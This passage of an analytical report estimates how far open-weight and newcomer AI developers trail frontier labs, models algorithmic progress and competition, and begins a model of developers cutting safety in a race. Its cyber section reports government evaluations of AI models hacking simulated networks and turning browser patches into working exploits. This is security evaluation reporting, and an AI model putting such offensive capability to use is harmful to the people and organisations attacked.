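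The rise in Epoch's estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models has two likely causes besides any real weakness. Epoch AI treated models as equal only if they were within one point of each other, a stricter rule than it used for open models. It also left out Llama, which was the best open model for part of the period. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Every frontier model since 2023 had been American.

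Epoch's scores also change as new test results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the edition used for the Chinese comparison and 146.5 in the May 2026 edition. Since Epoch equates eight points with four to six months, a revision of that size corresponds to a month or more.

### Cyber tests

Lags in hacking ability matter most for safety, because defenders can use the time to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in the summer of 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

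The four-month end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

The seven-month end of the range comes from longer exercises in simulated networks. In one of them, the model must take over a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against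 a well-protected company.

The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, one attempt at a network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus may not mind using a weaker model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a cyber-task version of its index. That overlaps with AISI's range. Both estimates measure past lags, and AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict when open models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were some of the largest AISI had seen.

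Other government tests suggest that newcomers still trailed the leaders in cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cyber tasks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American leaders at turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks.

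A model can be dangerous while it is still well behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The date on which a closed model could first do this is of little use to a defender who needs to know whether an attack is possible this week.

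### Public and private tests

In 2026 the team behind a private programming test called WeirdML compared open and closed models on 17 tests, using about 110 measurements of the lag between them. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. In both groups the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

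The obvious explanation for the difference is that open developers train towards the public tests. They may leave test questions in their training text, or train on very similar tasks and choose the version of the model that scores best. Epoch gives this as one reason why its four-month figure may be too low. If this also affects private tests to a lesser degree, the lag in everyday work could be longer than ten months, but this is speculation.

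Hosting may explain some of the difference. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's service, so they use a copy of the open model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. Faulty settings at that company can make the model slightly worse, and the tester may never notice. This would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests.

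The WeirdML team also had to decide which lags to trust, because few tests cover every important model. If testers skipped a model that would probably have passed a score first, the lag is measured from or to the wrong date. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled some. Luck also biases the results. The first model to pass a score has often had a lucky run, and closed developers get more chances at an early one because testers usually try more closed models than open ones. For these reasons, eight to ten months is probably somewhat too long, but I expect the true lag in general ability to be closer to that than to three months.

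### Whether the lag is growing

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the trend. They work for SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm that sells subscriptions and financial models of AI companies. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose tests for each partly by "personal taste", and measure how long open developers took to match each era's first leading model.

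In the first era, open developers took well over a year, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, they matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era.

Much of the disagreement is about when open developers matched o1-preview. The WeirdML team chose January 2025, because R1 had beaten o1-preview on several individual tests. Cloutier and colleagues averaged several tests, found R1 still 12 points short, and chose May, when DeepSeek released an improved R1. If the January date is right, the second era took 4.3 months instead of 8.5, and the third was no faster. With only three eras to compare, that much uncertainty about one of them is too great to establish a trend.

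Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that public tests have limits. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined score, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a calculation by a single programmer, also finds a shrinking lag. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2.2 and 3.4 months for the best open models of 2026. The 9.8-month figure is doubtful because it rests on matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, while Epoch's index puts V3 more than five points ahead of that model. yaroslavvb notes that the Artificial Analysis index relies on today's hard tests, on which old models all score low and their order is noisy.

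AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, again using data collected by others, found that the general lag had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Open models were clearly further behind in 2023 than they are now. It is uncertain whether they have fallen further behind since R1. The best evidence that they have is that public and private tests show the same pattern.

All of these measurements start at a model's release, not at the end of its training. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. Leaders also withhold some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Newcomers are therefore further behind the leaders' internal models than behind the ones they sell, though outsiders can't measure how much further.

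### Open-weight developers and newcomers

Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for newcomers' models, because established companies release them too. Google publishes its Gemma models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, nearly twice as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Llama drew level with the frontier in 2024, but Meta is one of the world's richest companies, so this doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

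This matters less for recent figures, because the results since July 2024 hardly changed when the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models. Since that month, the measured lag has mostly been that of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The first three are young companies, but Alibaba is a very large one.

Some newcomers also keep their models closed. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. A comparison of open and closed models groups xAI with the leading closed developers, even though it is a newcomer.

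The usual method also tracks only the best open model at any time, so it measures how far behind the most successful entrant is. Reflection AI's Beam was roughly level with GLM-5.2, which was four months older. By yaroslavvb's calculation, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed models when it was new, so Reflection AI, a newcomer with $4.7 billion, was seven or eight months behind. Smaller entrants are probably further behind, but nobody measures their lag.

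### The falling cost of reaching a fixed level

The compute needed to reach any given level of performance falls every year. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is about one eighty-sixth of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4. In January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. However, the Grok 4 figure is speculative, and xAI's models are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods.

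Estimates of the usual rate vary widely. Anson Ho collected several for Epoch AI, including two from his own studies and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
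| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | not given |

Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

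The low and high estimates partly measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining and starts from a formula for a model's loss L:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, E is the unavoidable loss, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both grow exponentially with time:

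effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

They choose a and b to fit the published results of many models. The formula depends on the date but not on the developer, so it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. That is a poor assumption for comparing newcomers with leaders. Ho now accepts Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

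MIRI uses a simpler method. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, it lists the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through their compute and release dates. This measures *catch-up*, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. Catch-up includes gains from distillation, which doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a level for the first time, so it can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

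Yearly rates extrapolated from short periods can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives yearly rates for different capability levels that range from 2-fold, based on two models released five weeks apart, to about 30,000-fold.

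A critic blamed the high average on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Removing both lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so he withdrew the claim. He still thought the method exaggerates progress because developers train newer models more heavily towards the tests. Even so, he predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in the following year, far above the older estimate of threefold.

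The choice of performance level also affects how much progress is credited to better methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods soon reach an easy target with extra compute, so better methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, old methods might need a practically unlimited amount of compute, and better methods get nearly all the credit. Improvements whose benefit depends on scale make the credit even harder to assign.

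Catch-up is the more relevant measure for newcomers, and a rate of 10-fold or more a year seems more likely than 3-fold. But the evidence is too poor to support a precise figure.

### The rising cost of leading

The largest training runs use more and more compute, even as old capabilities get cheaper. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or nearly 4-fold a year.

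Training Grok 4 would cost about $690 million and training Kimi K2.5 about $8 million, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 per hour. To finish training Grok 4 in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 such chips, roughly 70 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost over $4 billion, not including buildings and electricity.

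A developer can sometimes lead with a smaller training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so the compute used to train the final model is only a rough guide to the cost of leading. Leaders also release models much more often than they used to. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new one every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

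Few developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's tables include at least six: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Google almost certainly has too, but Epoch lists the compute of its recent Gemini models as unknown. It is unclear how many developers have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 and Grok 4 used more than that, but Epoch has no estimates for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch's estimates for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models are all below 10²⁵ FLOP, even though some of these models came within months of the frontier.

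A rough calculation shows how the two trends combine. Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a newcomer, the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor r each year. If the newcomer's compute grows as fast as the leader's, it can match what the leader had t years ago when

(g × r)^t = k, or t = ln k / (ln g + ln r)

If k is 10, roughly the gap between leading American companies and their Chinese rivals, and g is 4, the lag is 11 months when r is 3, seven and a half months when r is 10, and five months when r is 60. The full range of disputed efficiency values therefore changes the lag by only about a factor of two, and most of these results fall within the range that researchers have measured.

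If a newcomer's compute does not grow, however, the gap k quadruples every year. With r at 10, the newcomer's lag then lengthens by about four and a half months a year, even though its models would keep getting better.

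## Whether new entrants speed up progress

A new company can spread AI capabilities widely without changing when anyone first reaches them. DeepSeek's release of R1 gave many people a reasoning model they could run and modify, but OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier. It is harder to tell whether R1 also made the next advance arrive sooner, because that depends on what OpenAI and its rivals would have done without R1.

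### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the spread of capabilities with two functions. A developer's money buys compute, and the compute buys performance:

b = fₕ(i)

p = fₐ(b) = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the number of dollars the developer spends on training compute, b is the compute in FLOP, and p is performance on a direct measure such as loss. The function fₕ stands for the price of hardware and fₐ for algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so if fₜ is the two combined in year t,

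fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

for any sum i. This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance each year, for large spenders as well as small ones.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a "Capability X" that requires a given level of performance. The large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has more advanced capabilities.

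To put dates on this, suppose that each dollar buys g times as much effective compute every year. A newcomer that spends one k-th of the leader's sum reaches the leader's present level when g^t = k, or after

t = ln k / ln g

years. If the newcomer spends a fiftieth as much, it needs 3.6 years when g is 3 and 1.4 years when g is 16. The leader improves at the same rate in the meantime, so the newcomer stays 3.6 or 1.4 years behind.

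Those waits are much longer than the measured lags, which run from about four to ten months. For a newcomer with a fiftieth of the leader's budget to be only four months behind, g would have to be 50³, or 125,000. If g is between 3 and 16, a newcomer four months behind would have to spend 40% to 70% as much as the leader. Neither figure is believable, so the example must leave something out.

Pilz and colleagues name three simplifications in their model: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. The first has a large effect on the newcomer's lag. If both developers' compute grows fourfold a year, the lag is 19 months at the low efficiency rate and 11 at the high one. The second simplification understates the lag, because leaders keep some methods secret and some design their own chips.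 The third overstates it, because a newcomer can distill a leader's model or start from open weights.

The factor of fifty may also be wrong. It resembles comparisons between one newcomer's final training run and a leader's whole effort. Epoch AI puts the gap in total compute between leading American companies and their Chinese rivals closer to tenfold. When budgets are growing, a tenfold gap produces a lag of less than a year, so it is not surprising that the best-funded newcomers stay that close to the leaders. It would be much more surprising if a newcomer did so while spending a fiftieth as much and without training on anyone else's outputs.

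A leader can lose its advantage when performance nears a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves results very little and other developers catch up. But where products compete directly, as in automated share trading, a slightly better product can still earn most of the money.

These equations do not include the number of developers, and efficiency improves at a rate that nobody in the model affects. The model therefore explains why falling costs let newcomers in, but it cannot show whether their arrival speeds up progress.

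### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from similar ingredients and conclude that leaders will eventually have little advantage. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better methods make that compute go 2.8 times as far. Loss depends on effective compute C according to

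L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so after t years the gap in loss is

1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

with C₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount that $1,000 buys at the start. Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap must close in the end. It first widens, because the leader's term shrinks faster, and it peaks after

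t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

The formulas give these values:

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Meek model's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
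| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that the meek developer falls almost half a year further behind the leader every year, even as its loss approaches the leader's. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on whether the remaining gap of a few hundredths in loss matters.

Small differences between models could matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues point out that only a small share of tokens involve elementary arithmetic, so a model can learn arithmetic with little change in its average loss. They also find that a leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes a 500-step job in 61% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes in less than 1%. In competitive games, a slightly better player can win nearly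 every time.

The floor of 1.7 comes from predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that human text does not contain. This is a serious reservation because developers such as Reflection AI now spend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

The assumption that better methods help both developers equally is also doubtful. Hans Gundlach's other 2025 study, on the origins of algorithmic progress, found that most of the gain from new methods went to developers whose compute kept growing. If so, a developer with $1,000 a year would improve by less than 2.8-fold.

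The data are mixed. Among models that cost customers between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best now score close to the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute. By that measure, the gap with the best models looked constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, whereas their model predicted a peak around 2027.

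People who rent a model may catch up sooner than people who train one. When the cost of running models falls tenfold, a customer can afford a model with ten times as many parameters, which would take a hundred times as much compute to train under the Chinchilla rule. But unlike either group, an actual newcomer raises money, so its budget can grow as fast as the leader's or faster.

### How much sooner would more teams succeed?

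Economists have studied races to a discovery since long before language models. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered n identical firms that compete for a prize which only the first to succeed will receive. Each firm has a constant chance h per year of succeeding, and the firms' luck is independent. The expected time until somebody succeeds is

1 / (n × h)

years. If h is 0.2, a single team expects to take five years, five teams one year and ten teams six months. The benefit of another team shrinks quickly. A sixth team brings the first success forward by two months, while a fifty-first saves less than a day.

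Competition also changes how hard each firm tries. In Loury's model a firm pays its whole research cost x at the start, so its expected profit is

P × h / (a + h + r) − x

where P is the value of the prize, a is the combined success rate of its rivals and r is the interest rate at which it discounts future income. More rivals mean a smaller chance that x will pay off, so each firm spends less. The total effort still rises, and the first success still comes earlier.

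Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. Their firms pay a fixed cost F at the start and then a running cost x until somebody wins:

(P × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F

In this case, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A firm that wins gives up the value of still being in the race. More rivals reduce that value, so winning soon becomes more attractive compared with staying in the race.

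Entry brings the discovery forward in both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's. Suppose the number of teams doubles from five to ten. If each team's yearly chance of making the discovery falls from 0.2 to 0.15, as might happen in Loury's model, the expected wait drops from a year to eight months. If the chance rises to 0.25, as might happen in Lee and Wilde's, the wait drops to just under five months. AI companies have costs like those in both models, since buying a cluster resembles Loury's up-front payment, while salaries and short-term chip contracts resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost.

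That conclusion holds only if the teams are independent, and AI developers often aren't. They read the same papers and hire from the same few companies. If twelve teams are pursuing only three different ideas, and teams with the same idea succeed or fail together, they speed up progress only as much as three independent teams would. With h at 0.2, the wait is then 20 months, compared with five months for twelve independent teams. Loury found that competing firms duplicate each other's work and spend more in total than would be best for society. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz built a model in which the number of firms affects neither the number of research projects nor the effort spent on each. A newcomer there only takes over a project that another firm would have run.

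The limited supply of chips is the other difficulty. In Loury's model, a new firm brings new resources, but factories can make only so many advanced chips in the short run, so a newcomer's chips are ones that another developer can't have. Suppose a single team with every available chip would expect to make a discovery in two years, and the chips are instead split equally among four teams.

- If a team's chance of success is proportional to its chips, the four teams also expect to take two years.
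- If it grows only with the square root of the number of chips, the four teams take one year, because small clusters use their chips more productively.
- If it grows with the number of chips to the power 1.5, perhaps because the discovery is only visible in large experiments, the four teams take four years.

The experiments on scale suggest that AI research contains all of these cases. The Transformer needed one machine with eight chips, so dividing the chips among many teams would probably have helped somebody find it. The error in Kaplan's advice on model size only became obvious in large training runs, and splitting the chips would have delayed the correction. Over several years, more buyers can also lead manufacturers to build more factories, which weakens the objection.

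### Whether a close rival makes a leader hurry

Even a newcomer that discovers nothing can change what the leader does. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this research, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn with the innovation minus the profit it would earn otherwise. A rival can reduce either profit.

Newcomers can give a leading AI company a reason to build a better model, but not if they would match that model too quickly. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a month from its current model, and a better one would cost $1 billion to build and earn $150 million a month. Over a year without rivals, the new model would add only $600 million, so the leader keeps selling the old one. Kenneth Arrow described this reluctance in 1962, and economists call it the *replacement effect*. If an open-weight model matches the old one and cuts its earnings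 to $10 million a month, the new model would add $140 million a month, or $1.68 billion over a year, so the leader builds it. But if newcomers would match the new model after only six months, it would add just $840 million before then, which is less than it would cost to build.

A newcomer can therefore speed up a leader or discourage it, depending on how quickly the newcomer follows. Patents protect leaders in some industries, but AI developers rely mainly on secrecy and a head start. Gilbert finds that competition is more likely to discourage research when inventors lack exclusive rights, though with important exceptions.

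A newcomer's effect on the leader also depends on how far behind it is. In some of the patent races that Gilbert describes, experience counts for so much that a firm far enough behind can't win and might as well drop out, so the leader carries on as if it were alone. He compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat doesn't need more sail because it only has to block the others' wind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a small lead can be enough to keep rivals out, but that vigorous competition can return once a follower has a way to jump ahead. Arcee, whose model never approached the frontier, probably had no effect on OpenAI's plans. DeepSeek is more likely to have had one, because R1 matched a capability that OpenAI had only just started to sell.

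In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found an inverted U, with innovation first rising and then falling as competition increases. They explain it with two kinds of industry. Where firms have similar technology, tougher competition lowers the profits of those that don't innovate, so firms innovate to get ahead. Where one firm already leads, tougher competition reduces what a laggard would earn by catching up, so it innovates less. As competition increases, more industries come to have a clear leader, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

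"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" uses the patents that British firms took out in the United States to test the theory that competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. Applying the result to AI is risky. Each industry in the model has exactly two firms, no others can enter, and a leader gains nothing from moving further ahead because its rival automatically copies the previous step. AI leaders do try to extend their leads. Nobody has established whether the AI industry is on the rising or falling side of the curve, so we can't use the inverted U to predict whether one more competitor would speed up progress.

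Gilbert concludes that economic theory makes no prediction about competition and innovation that holds across all markets. But he finds some evidence that competitive markets produce more new products, and little evidence that monopolies do. This is a modest reason to expect new entrants in AI to help progress on balance.

### What a newcomer's methods are worth to a leader

Newcomers can also speed up progress at the frontier by giving leaders better methods. Shortly after R1 came out, Epoch AI distinguished this from distillation, which mostly produces an access effect. DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, including its way of balancing the load among experts and a more compact form of attention, should also improve models larger than any yet built. A leader that adopts them gets a better model from the same chips.

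If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A published method that doubles effective compute, as the Muon optimizer may roughly do, would then save the leader about ln 2 / ln 12 of a year, or a little over three months.

In such a case, the leader gains at most three months. It gains nothing if it had already found an equivalent method and kept it secret. If somebody else would have published the method a year later, the leader is ahead of schedule only for that year. A stream of useful methods could keep it permanently ahead, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published several, but outsiders can't see which of these methods the leaders use.

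### How leaders responded to R1 and later open models

In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, leading AI developers took several steps that look like reactions to it, though some were clearly under way before the release.

A week after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote on X that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. His remark is good evidence that he felt pressure. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3-mini in December and had already planned to release it around the end of January, so its release on 31 January is no evidence that the pressure changed anything.

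OpenAI priced o3-mini 63% below o1-mini, which it had launched less than five months earlier. The cut can't simply be credited to DeepSeek, whose R1 was cheaper still, because prices were already falling fast. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. They chose this rate, the slowest of several estimates, partly to limit the influence of competition. At that rate, the price would have fallen by about 57% over the same period anyway.

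Not every developer has had to match the prices of cheap open models. In AISI's hacking exercises of summer 2026, Claude Opus still cost many times as much to run as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Customers evidently still pay far more for a model they consider better.

Leaders' spending did not fall after R1. The day after its release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years, which they must have begun negotiating before R1 appeared. In February, xAI released Grok 3, which had taken at least 30 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. xAI must also have committed that compute before R1's release. These examples show at most that leaders did not cancel their plans in response to R1.

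Secrecy also began earlier. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They give competitive advantage and possible misuse as reasons. OpenAI became slightly more open after the release of R1, which displayed its reasoning in full. In February 2025 it started to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, though not all of it. Its product chief, Kevin Weil, had said that users wanted this but that showing everything would let competitors distill the model.

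OpenAI changed course most clearly on open weights. On the day it released o3-mini, Altman said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source and needed a different strategy. He was answering questions about DeepSeek's success, so R1 probably contributed to the change, though OpenAI had other reasons to want developers to build on its models. It released gpt-oss-120b that August.

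Reactions to the open-weight releases of 2026 are even harder to identify, because leaders now release models so often. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. If a leader releases a model every 51 days, the average that Cloutier and colleagues found for OpenAI and Anthropic, any 30-day period has a 59% chance of containing a release. A leader can also change a price or a launch date within weeks of a rival's release, but a new frontier model takes months to develop. If Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 led a company to start a larger project, the result might not appear until late 2026 or 2027.

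Anthropic's response to distillation is much better documented, because the company stated its reasons in its public reports and its complaint to US senators. Its measures are meant to slow newcomers down and do not by themselves advance frontier capabilities.

Shorter gaps between releases are weak evidence that competition speeds up leading companies, because a company can release the same year's progress in seven small steps instead of two large ones. Better evidence would come from internal plans that changed after a rival's launch, or from comparing research areas where newcomers were close behind the leaders with areas where they were not, but researchers currently have neither.

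### Why spending on compute can rise when training gets cheaper

After R1, many commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, invoked the *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently lowers its cost so much that people use more of it. Epoch AI thinks the analogy is weak, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use. It argues that spending on AI compute will probably rise, but for a different reason.

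The argument turns on how easily AI can replace other things that people buy, above all human labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the simplest version,

spending on AI / spending on everything else ∝ (price of AI)^(1 − σ)

if other prices stay the same. If σ is 2 and the price of AI halves, its share relative to everything else doubles. If σ is 0.5, the share falls by 29%. Epoch expects AI to replace labour well enough to put σ above one. It adds the performance effect: when each chip produces a better model, a very large training run becomes a more attractive investment.

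As evidence, the paper cites spending on AI compute, which grew more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors, growing more confident in AI, could have paid for both the chips and the research that improved the methods.

The history of ordinary computers gives reasons for caution about the future. As prices collapsed, spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US economic output in 2000, but then its share declined. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, because a person gets little from a second phone. Something similar could happen to chatbots. But if AI learns to do most human jobs, the possible market is far larger, because wages make up about 60% of US output and all computing hardware about 0.6%. In that case,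 a newcomer that makes training cheaper could give leading companies a reason to buy more chips, which would speed up progress at the frontier even if the newcomer never reached it.

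## Models of safety cooperation among many developers

A new developer can also affect how careful the others are, whether or not it makes them faster. Four models of this effect represent AI development as a race in which carelessness helps, a decision that any one developer can make for everybody, a treaty that countries are free to stay out of, and a pause during which a rival catches up. All their percentages depend on assumed values, so the directions of the effects matter more than the sizes.

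### A race in which carelessness helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c uniformly at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The importance of skill relative to risk-taking is μ. If μ is small, a mediocre team can overtake almost any rival by skipping precautions.

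In the simplest case, nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The teams reach an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own choice, when the two effects balance:

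s × e / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams take full precautions. The benefit of skipping precautions doesn't depend on the number of rivals, but the expected harm falls as that number grows, because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. When μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take full precautions, four teams accept a 50% chance of disaster, and ten accept an 80% chance.

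If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. The runner-up could draw level only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to cut its safety further. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams usually brings the runner-up closer and makes the leader less careful.

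The remaining case, in which each team knows only its own capability, is less straightforward. A team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams are more careless. Adding teams makes each one less careful, but it also makes it less likely that a weak team wins. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

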